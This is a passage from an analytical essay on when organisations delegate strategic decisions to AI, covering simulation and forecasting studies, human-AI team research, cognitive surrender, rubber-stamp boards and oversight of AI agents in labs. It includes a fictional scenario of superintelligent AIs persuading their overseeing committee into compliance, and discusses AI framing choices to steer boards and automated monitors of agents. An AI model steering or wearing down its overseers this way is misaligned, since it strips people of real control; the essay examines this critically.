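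This is weak evidence that AI makes a better chief executive. The researchers compared GPT-4o with only four people, the two best students and two executives, according to their article as reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024). One of the researchers also founded the company that made the game. Keeping the job was half of the task, and GPT-4o failed at it despite leading on profit.

### Running a battery company

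Allen and McDonald ran a much larger test of the same kind. They had 34 AI models play Back Bay Battery, a game that business schools use to teach strategy. The player runs a company that gets about 80 percent of its revenue from an established battery technology and also has a new one that might replace it. Each year for eight years, the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides the research budget. Investing too little in the new technology leaves the company behind, but investing too early can bankrupt it.

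Some models had probably read about the game during training. When the researchers asked six models how to win it, four described the game in detail. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers and rewrote the introduction. When they asked about the game under its new name, none of the six gave useful advice.

The models' scores improved steadily until early 2025, when several beat the average of 249 MBA students who had played the same game. Later models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than both the earlier models and the students. These later models made large profits from the old technology but neglected the new one. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated reason for not investing in the new technology one year was "preserving our limited capital for the core business".

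The students are an imperfect comparison. They were taking a course that covered this kind of technological change, so they may have expected it in the game, and they played unsupervised at home.

The ranking also depends on what counts as success. Allen and McDonald gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. In an invented example, an AI scores 0.9 on profit, 0.4 on revenue and 0.1 on the new technology, while a student scores 0.5 on all three. With equal weights the student wins, 0.50 to 0.47. If profit counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the AI wins, 0.575 to 0.50. A board that wants cash now could reasonably prefer the AI, so a low score doesn't always mean bad judgment. But the newer models' simulated boards also tended to fire them earlier, for heavy losses or for repeatedly missing sales forecasts, and that is harder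 to excuse as a result of different priorities.

### Forecasting which projects raise money

Forecasts are the easiest part of strategic judgment to score, because they can eventually be checked against what happened. A fair test also needs forecasts about the future, since a model may have read about past events in training. In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. At the end of October 2025 they asked models and people which projects would raise the most, and they published the predictions before the results came in.

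The models and the people all saw the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and the money raised so far. Each model compared every possible pair of projects twice, once in each order, for 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on video calls, without access to AI or the internet.

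The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered 79 percent of the pairs correctly. The best of the three investors got 67 percent right and the worst about 52 percent, barely better than chance. The managers' combined ranking got 56 percent right.

Gemini's lead over the best investor may be partly luck. On the researchers' main measure, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings, Gemini scored 0.74 and the investor 0.45. By their test, a gap that large would arise by luck about 6 percent of the time. They also tried about 20 models, so the top scorer was probably a little lucky. A second test on 26 new projects reduces this worry, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models again did well. However, they did less well than before, and no people took part in that test.

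An investor who can fund only a few projects doesn't need to rank all 30. Based on calculations from the paper's figures, the five most successful projects raised nearly nine-tenths of all the money, so an investor's results depend almost entirely on finding them. The five projects that the managers collectively ranked highest raised 85 percent as much as the best possible five. Eleven models also picked projects that raised more than 83 percent as much, but the best investor's picks raised only 50 percent. A crowd of ordinary managers therefore picked the winners about as well as the best models did, even though it ranked the other projects badly.

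Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde give three reasons why AI might forecast better than people. It can weigh more information at once, its training covers far more cases, and it gives more consistent answers, whereas a person may judge the same plan differently on different days. They also cite earlier research in which experienced experts often did no better than chance, so the human standard may be low.

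They also set out the objections. Some strategy scholars argue that the best strategies come from new theories about how a market could work, and that a model trained on existing text can only recombine old ones. Others argue that some future outcomes have no known probabilities, or that good judgment relies on experience that nobody has written down. The Kickstarter test doesn't settle these arguments, because it involved predicting how the public would respond to products that somebody else had already designed, and the results arrived within weeks.

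Many strategic decisions also change the thing that people are trying to predict. Whether an acquisition succeeds depends partly on how well the buyer combines the two companies and how competitors react. A model might predict demand for a new product very well and still choose a bad series of investments. In these studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best at predicting Kickstarter results but did worse than the average student at running the battery company.

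The Kickstarter result therefore supports using AI to screen large numbers of proposals from written summaries, which the researchers say is where their findings apply most directly. But Csaszar said in Smelser (2026), *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, that his team was not claiming that strategy had reached its "chess moment", when machines overtake the best people.

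None of these experiments tested AI on public policy. Skill at forecasting might help a government predict what a new law would do, but people change their behavior in response to laws, and their reactions can take years to appear. Governments have one advantage over companies, which is that they can sometimes try a policy in a few towns first and compare them with similar towns. Such a trial could show whether the AI predicted the results better than officials did, but not whether it had chosen the right goals.

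### Average scores and unusual decisions

A good average can hide the decisions on which a model is weak, as the overall agreement scores for security software did. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to explain why users run into those weak spots more often than the average suggests. The bridge's supports are questions the AI can answer reliably, and the bridge sags more where they are farther apart. Half the gaps between supports are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters, so the average gap is 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on the long gaps, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 meters.

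A user who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 meters would wrongly trust the bridge based on the simple average. Doubling the number of supports cuts the gaps to 1 and 4 meters, but the user still spends 80 percent of the walk on the longer ones. In this picture, a better model fails less badly, but its failures can still surprise people.

Gans offers a theory and doesn't measure any real system, but the theory suggests a problem for strategy. A company's biggest decisions often have the fewest precedents, so they may fall in the longest gaps. If they do, scores from 30 Kickstarter projects are weak evidence about whether to trust the same model with a merger between two shipping companies. Gans also shows that an AI is worth more to people who can see where it is reliable, but learning that takes repeated feedback, which strategic decisions rarely provide.

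### Acting on the belief

In a poll of 500 chief executives, 94 percent thought AI could offer better advice than at least one of their directors, according to INSEAD's *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*. That is a low bar, because each executive needed to think of only one weak director. Giving advice also isn't the same as making decisions. Some organizations have gone further, and in October 2025 Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board.

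People delegate based on what they think the AI can do. In the earlier merger example, the AI's chance of deciding well was 0.70 alone and 0.66 with a human reviewer, so delegating was better. Suppose the directors believe those numbers, but the AI's chance alone is really 0.60. They will delegate and end up with about six more bad decisions per hundred than if they had kept the choice. Directors who underestimate an AI may instead keep decisions that it would make better.

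AI can also make an analysis look more thorough without making it more accurate. The Academy of Management, a scholarly association, summarizes an experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim in which managers evaluated strategic options under time pressure. Those who used AI considered more factors, but their predictions were no better. A board could therefore trust an AI because it lists many risks, even if its predictions are no more accurate.

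A false belief about speed is easier to correct than one about judgment. If a crew thinks it has 5 seconds to respond to a missile and actually has 90, it can discover the mistake by timing a test. Directors who wrongly believe that an AI picks better acquisitions can't run a similar test, and when a deal goes badly they can blame the economy. They would feel the same pressure to delegate as directors whose AI really was better.

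## What does human approval still do when the AI is trusted more?

Directors who believe that an AI picks better acquisitions than they do can keep meeting and signing its proposals, but their approval becomes a formality once nobody seriously checks what they sign. Unlike a Patriot missile crew, they have months to decide, so a lack of time doesn't explain why they stop checking.

### How approval becomes nominal

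In a fictional scenario set in 2028, a committee has formal authority over a large number of superintelligent AIs, which are instructed to obey it. The AIs work out a complicated treaty with their Chinese counterparts and put it into effect, and the committee lets them. Its members had objected to earlier plans, but each time the AIs calmly showed them their mistake, and they gave in, feeling that they had only held things up.

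The same thing could happen on a company's board with a much weaker AI, though a story isn't evidence that it will. It starts with the choice of options. Suppose an AI searches 400 companies for a possible acquisition, shows the directors three, and recommends one. The directors may argue about those three for months, but they never see the other 397. Cutting the list from 400 companies to one takes about 8.6 halvings, and the AI did about 7 of them.

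According to *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on long-term work with AI, an AI can gain influence over a decision by framing the problem, proposing how to judge success or recommending when to stop, even if its share of the work hardly changes. The hours directors spend on a decision are therefore a poor guide to who is steering it.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that human supervision can become a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default recommendation. They expect this where people face high pressure or a high volume of decisions. A board that faces neither can also become a rubber stamp if its members learn that objecting does them no good.

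Suppose a director has no idea how often her objections will succeed, so she treats every success rate as equally likely. After losing *n* objections in a row, she should estimate her chance of winning the next one at 1/(*n* + 2), or 1 in 3 after the first loss. If an objection costs the board $50,000 in time and stopping a bad deal saves $500,000, objecting is worthwhile only if she thinks its chance of success is at least 10 percent. After nine losses her estimate is 1 in 11, so she stops objecting.

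She has reason to stop objecting, since by her own estimate it now costs more than it saves. But once she stops, she also stops learning, so her estimate stays at 1 in 11 even if the supplier replaces the model or the company enters a market the AI knows little about.

Her estimate may also have been wrong from the start, because she sees whether her objection won, not whether it was correct. Suppose 20 of every 100 objections are correct, but the AI talks the board out of 15 of those 20. She wins 5 and concludes that she is right one time in twenty, when she is right one time in five. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites research showing that language models can be exceptionally persuasive, even when they convey misinformation. The results of the deals usually come too late to correct her estimate.

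### When a reviewer lowers the score

The director might be right to stop. In the earlier model, delegating a slow decision is the better choice when the AI alone decides well more often than the AI and a reviewer together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. It compared tasks using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

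| Comparison | *g* | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two did alone. The loss came from tasks where the AI was stronger. There, *g* was −0.54, which means that the average combination did worse than about 70 percent of the AI's results on its own, if scores follow a bell curve. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a board would.

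In one set of experiments, people decided when to accept an AI's answer on different tasks. The interface, the AI's accuracy and the pool of participants were the same for each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone got 73 percent right, people alone got 55 percent, and the two together got 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI again got 73 percent, but people got 81 percent and the two together got 90 percent. People were good at deciding when to accept the AI's answer only in the bird task. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

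The result supports the idea that better judgment creates pressure to delegate, with some limits. Luck helps decide which of two scores is higher, so comparing the combination with the higher score puts the combination at a slight disadvantage. The results also varied enormously, almost entirely because of real differences among the experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one organization. About 85 percent of the measurements came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of options and the researchers could score the choice, whereas a decision such as a merger has no known correct answer to score against.

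These experiments predate most use of generative AI, which writes text or produces images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found almost the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

Almost none of the studies were in the earlier set, so this is new evidence. It isn't an independent replication, though, because the same three researchers designed both. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The second result is also weaker than the total suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the AI working alone.

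The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but this is a correlation and could have other causes. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Still, both analyses give reason to doubt that final sign-off is a good role for a person who knows less than the AI.

### Cognitive surrender

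In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School studied what people do with an AI's answer when they could check it themselves. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator strategically and keeps thinking about the problem.

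The researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who answered puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle, a pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a confident explanation.

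In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People who had it got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half the questions, and when it gave a wrong answer they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. Having the chatbot also raised their confidence by almost 12 percentage points, although it was wrong about half the time. The odds that a person would follow a wrong answer more than tripled with each standard deviation of extra trust in AI.

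The participants may not have been foolish, though. People with the chatbot got about 51 percent right on average across the two conditions, compared with 46 percent without it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Whether surrender does harm depends on how often the AI is right.

Their figures can also be used to estimate how much such a reviewer would help. Across the three experiments, people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer corrected it 19.7 percent of the time. In the first experiment, they rejected 7.3 percent of its correct answers. If they reviewed 100 decisions by an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, they would fix about 6 of its 30 mistakes and spoil about 5 of its 70 correct decisions, leaving 71 correct. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, they would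 fix about 2 mistakes and spoil about 7 correct decisions, leaving 85 correct. Their review would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 73 percent of the time. This assumes that people review a good AI the same way as a bad one, and that directors review mergers the same way as students and online volunteers review puzzles.

In the second experiment, people with only 30 seconds per question followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3 percent of the time, and people with no limit did so 74.6 percent of the time. When people rejected a wrong answer, those with the deadline were less likely to find the right one. More time therefore improved people's own reasoning but didn't make them more willing to overrule the AI. We would expect this if they deferred because they trusted its judgment.

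In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus entry in a lottery, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. If feedback caused most of the improvement, it would probably be harder to reproduce in strategic decisions, where feedback arrives years later.

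Because following good advice is sensible, Marcoccia and colleagues gave people an AI whose advice was almost always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and always allowed "I don't know" as an answer. In one experiment, 44 percent of answers were "I don't know" without the AI and 3 percent with it. In another, people answered correctly 28 percent of the time without the AI and 10 percent with it, while their average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

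Penalizing errors helped only a little. When people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2 to 8 percent among those with the AI and from 32 to 41 percent among those without it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people asked for it, and the effect was just as large.

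These people had no way to discover that this AI was unreliable. They may have trusted it because other AI systems had served them well, and when the researchers checked, more advanced models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. So the experiments don't show that people would keep trusting an AI after seeing it fail, but they do show that having an answer on the screen makes people less willing to admit they don't know. A board admits this by postponing a deal or ordering another study. In the earlier merger example, waiting for a review cost only about 1 percent of the deal's value, so a board that loses the habit of waiting gives up cheap protection.

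*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, qualifies the finding about time. Some students had stopped judging what the AI was doing, and looser deadlines and a lecture and lab on working with AI were among the things that helped them start again. Extra time may help people who have also learned what to check. The researchers couldn't detect the surrender from multiple-choice survey answers and found it only when students described their experience in their own words.

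### What an accuracy score leaves out

All of these experiments score people on whether they reach the right answer. Vaccaro and her co-authors point out that organizations may have to keep a person involved anyway, for legal, ethical or safety reasons or because the AI doesn't share human values. A reviewer who lowers the score might therefore still be worth having.

Human approval can bring in values that the AI's instructions left out. Suppose directors tell an AI to maximize profit over ten years, and it recommends closing a factory that employs half of a small town. The directors then realize they would accept 2 percent less profit to keep the factory open. They couldn't have put this in the instructions, because it hadn't occurred to them before. If the AI was right about the profit, an accuracy score would count their refusal as a mistake. A director who no longer reads the proposals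 closely would also be unlikely to notice any values the AI had picked up in training.

People may know local facts that the AI can't find in any document. For example, a director may have heard over dinner that the founder of the target company plans to retire as soon as she sells it. But the director could tell the AI this before it makes its recommendation, so local knowledge is a better argument for consulting people early than for having them sign at the end. Final approval matters when someone doesn't realize that a fact is important until they see the proposal.

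**Accountability.** When a person signs, shareholders and courts know who has to answer for the decision, but the signature doesn't guarantee that this person could have prevented a mistake. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 work on the "moral crumple zone". The person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, as the front of a car crumples to absorb a crash. A director who signs proposals she can't assess gives the company someone to blame but doesn't improve its decisions.

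Human approval still gives a company a way to stop a disastrous decision. A board that approves 49 of the AI's 50 proposals may be doing its job if the fiftieth would have bankrupted the company. But directors who barely read the proposals might also approve 49 of them, so the approval rate can't show whether they would recognize the disastrous one. In the earlier merger example, review was worthwhile only if a disaster did at least about 47 times as much harm as a good deal did good, assuming the reviewer caught every disaster. If the directors would catch only one in five, about as often as Shaw and Nave's participants corrected the chatbot, the figure rises to about 233.

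A defender of delegation could accept all four and answer that people can get them without approving each decision. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. Under this definition, directors who let an AI choose acquisitions could still control the company, as long as they set the company's goals, can change them, and can tell whether it is meeting them.

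This is a strong reply, but it depends on the AI staying out of the work the directors keep. If the AI also proposes the company's goals, chooses the measures of success and reports on how its own acquisitions are doing, the directors have nothing independent to compare its account with. The framing problem then returns, because the AI is framing the goals and results as well as the deals. A board that wants to delegate acquisitions would do better to put its effort into setting goals and checking results than into approving each deal.

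### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI avatar, as the minister responsible for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts to companies. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek news report from the time, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and the government gave no details about how people would oversee it.

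Rama argued mainly that the AI would be more honest than officials, not that it would be faster or better at picking contractors. He said that Albania is a country of cousins where everybody knows somebody, and that technology has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals. This is a claim about the AI's judgment, but it concerns what Adelstein would call virtue rather than competence. Giving an official more time to decide wouldn't make him more impartial if his cousin worked in construction.

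Rama later described much narrower powers for Diella. In El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), he says that the government isn't delegating the responsibility to govern or make final decisions, and that Diella's job is to process data and give answers quickly. MIR Online's critical article *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* likewise notes that the government won't leave procurement exclusively to Diella. On this account, officials keep the legal authority and Diella advises them.

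A year later, Diella may not have been doing even that much. Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy minister, was still describing AI in procurement as a plan. The Media and Information Agency's undated press release, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives Ibrahimaj's target as the autumn of the following year. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), an Albanian news report from about October, reports her saying that it would start within the autumn. In 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, an Albanian report online by mid-November 2026, Diella presents a reform that centralizes procurement in a video message. She acts as a spokesperson there, and none of these reports describes a contract that she awarded.

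The case also shows the limits of the argument from honesty. El País reports that Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors put the director of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest, along with her deputy, in an investigation that includes accusations of rigging public tenders. The accusations are unproven and don't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But whoever controls an AI that awards contracts has more power than any single official who used to award them. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

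### A vote in Kazakhstan and a survey in Britain

Samruk-Kazyna, the Kazakh wealth fund, formally went further than Albania by giving the AI system SKAI a board vote. The board as a whole still makes the decisions, so SKAI's vote settles a matter by itself only when the other members split evenly. SKAI could have much more influence if other members defer to it. On a board of six people and one AI, four votes make a majority. If two of the people always vote the way the AI does, those three votes need only one more to win, though the minutes would record seven separate votes.

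Most executives who rely on AI haven't given it any formal role. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports a survey of business leaders in Britain by Confluent, which sells data-streaming software. Sixty-two percent said they use AI to make most of their decisions, and 46 percent said they rely on it more than on their colleagues' advice. Seventy percent second-guess their own judgment when the AI disagrees with them. More than a quarter had used it in hiring and firing.

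Confluent has a reason to publicize these figures, because its software supplies the up-to-date data that the surveyed leaders want their AI to have. The leaders also complained that they had too little time to analyze data before deciding, so the survey mixes the pressure to delegate for speed with the pressure to delegate for better judgment. Presumably they all kept their legal authority, since an executive who asks an AI whom to dismiss still signs the dismissal letter.

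The survey doesn't show what the AI decides. A manager who asks for a list of pros and cons and one who does whatever the AI recommends could both say they use it to make most of their decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno similarly complain that most research on AI advice in health, law and finance measures what people intend to do or say they do, and that few studies observe whether people check the AI before acting. If closed questions couldn't detect surrender among software students, a survey of executives probably can't either, so nobody yet knows how much executive approval has become nominal.

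## Can slow decisions become fast ones?

A board that has months to study an acquisition can lose that time even if its own procedures stay the same. A rival company that decides within days may buy the target before the directors finish. Or the directors' own AI may propose so many acquisitions that they have only minutes for each. Either way, the directors come under pressure to delegate even if they think their judgment is better than the AI's.

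### When a rival decides faster

Suppose an AI decides well 70 percent of the time alone and 80 percent of the time with the directors' review. Without rivals, a three-month review keeps 99 percent of the decision's value, so reviewing is worth about 0.79, compared with 0.70 for delegating, and the directors should keep the decision. Now suppose faster rivals buy 30 percent of the targets during the review, and that the company would have won all of them by letting its AI decide at once. Reviewing is then worth only about 0.55, so delegating is better. With these invented numbers, delegating becomes better once rivals take more than about one target in nine.

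The directors would still rather review the deal if they had unlimited time, so the pressure on them to delegate comes from speed, even though acquisitions used to be a slow decision. The two pressures are still distinct, but a whole field can't be permanently classed as fast or slow.

A rival's speed matters only if being first takes something away from everyone else. A company seeking a buyer usually gains from more bidders, so it can set a deadline for bids. Bidding early then gives no advantage, much as in a batch auction. A government deciding on the pension age has no rival to beat.

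In war, nobody can set such a date. The Cipher Brief's author wants people to stay in military planning, but if an enemy uses AI to revise its plans every hour, a plan that takes a day to write could be out of date before anyone uses it. The author's case for removing people from parts of cyber defense would then apply to planning too, except for long-range plans, such as where to build depots, for which a few hours don't matter.

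### When proposals outrun reviewers

Volume-driven pressure, which comes from having too many decisions to review, can turn into time pressure. Suppose ten reviewers spend 12 minutes on each proposal and together finish 400 a day, while an AI produces 500. After 30 working days, 3,000 proposals are waiting, which is seven and a half days of work. A proposal that could safely have waited a week would now expire before anyone reviewed it.

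Hiring three more reviewers would solve this problem. Giving each proposal another week would only postpone it, because the queue would keep growing. The reviewers could also keep up by spending 9.6 minutes on each proposal instead of 12. If the AI later produced 1,500 proposals a day, they would have 3.2 minutes for each. Their approval could become nominal this way without anyone deciding to delegate the decisions.

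Chin and colleagues treat these as two ways of losing control. They say that a system needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of its goals, and that it can fall short because it lacks either the power to act or the time to react. Hiring reviewers adds capacity, and an earlier warning adds reaction time. The table shows how each pressure responds to three changes.

| Pressure | A longer window for each decision | Three times as many reviewers | A limit on pace that binds everyone |
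|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Relieves it | Changes little, because each review takes as long as before | Relieves it if rivals set the window |
| **Volume** | Changes little while proposals keep piling up | Relieves it, unless proposals triple too | Relieves it if it limits the number of proposals |
| **Judgment** | Changes nothing | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

### Lists of targets in war

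The Cipher Brief describes an AI system that produces a list of targets from intercepted signals, images, network traffic and records of people's daily movements. A person reviews the list before commanders authorize strikes. Even in a war, these decisions can often wait, because a bridge or a weapons depot will usually be in the same place next week. The army can also leave an entry on the list alone, unlike a defender facing an incoming missile, who has to decide something.

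Suppose the system lists 100 fixed targets a day, and a careful review of one takes two hours. Five officers working eight hours each can review 20. If they have to clear the whole list, they have 24 minutes for each target. Suppose also that 5 percent of the entries are wrong, and that a careful review catches four-fifths of those errors while a hurried one catches a fifth. The officers would approve about one mistaken strike every five days if they reviewed carefully, compared with four a day if they hurried. With hurried reviews, the army would carry out about five times as many strikes and make twenty times as many mistakes.

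With 25 officers, the army could review the whole list carefully. A rule requiring two hours of review for each target would also ensure careful review, by limiting the army to about 20 strikes a day. Postponing the strikes wouldn't help, because another 100 targets would arrive the next day. If commanders rejected the review rule because the enemy would move its weapons out of the depots by the next day, they would be under pressure from speed as well. If they rejected it because they thought the list was more accurate than their officers, the pressure would come from the prospect of better judgment.

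Some targets can't wait, such as a truck-mounted launcher that drives away ten minutes after firing. An army that designs a quick procedure for the launcher and uses it for the whole target list also rushes decisions about depots, which could wait. CrowdStrike did something similar when it sent a non-urgent update through its fast channel. Keeping a separate queue for moving targets would take little effort.

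Checking an AI's answer can take far less work than finding it, as when the AI picks out one depot among 10,000 buildings and a reviewer checks only that building. The Cipher Brief article therefore overstates the dilemma in any such review when it argues that there is little point in using the AI if the reviewer redoes its work, and little point in having the reviewer otherwise. The reviewer can concentrate on facts that would change the decision, such as whether a family has moved in, but needs some source besides the AI's own summary, just as the Patriot crews needed one in 2003. The article accepts that reviewers still catch errors in some kinds of work, and adds that their corrections can help train the AI.

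### A software company that doubled its output

Developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reads before they are merged into the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that let its developers use AI coding tools without limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

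The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the study can't determine exactly how much of the increase AI caused. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

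The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Combining this growth with the study's review rates shows what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

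People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person read rose ninefold. AI tools reviewed many of those, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The study found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they weren't more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-authored change. These measures would miss faults that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers also note that developers may have used AI for the safer changes.

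Most code changes can wait a day for a reviewer, so a longer window would have done little. Doubling the number of reviewers would have brought each reviewer's load back to its old level, as should happen when the pressure comes from volume. The company also added to the pace by measuring success in merged pull requests, whether or not anyone had read them. He et al. recommend setting targets for review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person. That would be a bounded pre-authorization, whereas at this company, which changes went ahead unreviewed depended largely on the backlog.

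Pressure from volume can also turn into pressure from judgment. After a year without more reversals, managers may conclude that the AI reviews code as well as their staff do, and they might turn down more human reviewers even if they cost nothing. The study doesn't compare the quality of human and AI review, so it doesn't show whether the managers would be right.

One company might be unusual, and the evidence from public AI research code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined such code from 224 organizations. Another person reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among people who run fleets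 of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Their rate was already low before such tools were in use, so AI isn't the only reason their code gets less review.

### Inside the AI laboratories

AI companies use AI to build their next systems, and they face pressure from speed, volume and judgment at the same time. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company used a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured had reached the top level, where AI works without any person.

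The 26 percent figure is approximate. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task and used Claude to help rate them. Claude's ratings exactly matched those of staff 59 percent of the time and came within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched 35 percent of the time. The figure also doesn't measure delegation as defined here, because a person approves the result of work that Claude leads. Whether Anthropic has delegated that work depends on how closely the person checks it.

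About 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any moment in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At five seconds each, those decisions would occupy about 8,700 people full time. An automated monitor instead checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. More reviewers could read more of those transcripts, but they couldn't plausibly replace the monitors.

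Code is a more manageable problem, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint there too. Suppose a project used to take 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of review, and AI makes the writing eight times as fast. The project then takes 30 hours, 20 of them for review. An even faster AI could save at most another 10 hours, while dropping the review would save 20, so faster writing makes review look like the obvious thing to cut.

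Some of the delay may be safe to cut. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay, says that often nobody, including the AI, understands some AI-written code very well, but that much AI research can tolerate this because experiments tend to be small and self-contained, which limits the damage from an error. That argument doesn't extend to the code that monitors the AI agents.

Ryan Greenblatt argues that refusing to let AIs make decisions will become increasingly uncompetitive. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he uses "deferring" to mean that AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. He thinks people might keep the strategic decisions for a while if AIs are bad at them. Once AIs can reliably make their successors safer and wiser, he would hand over everything, because human thinking "could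 quickly become very uncompetitive".

Greenblatt suggests that AIs as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. If those AIs sat idle while people deliberated for a week, a company would lose the equivalent of about 30 weeks of work. It could reduce the loss by giving the AIs other work in the meantime, unless everything depended on the decision. Greenblatt says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. His argument is a forecast about AIs that companies may build, and it depends on rivals not slowing down.

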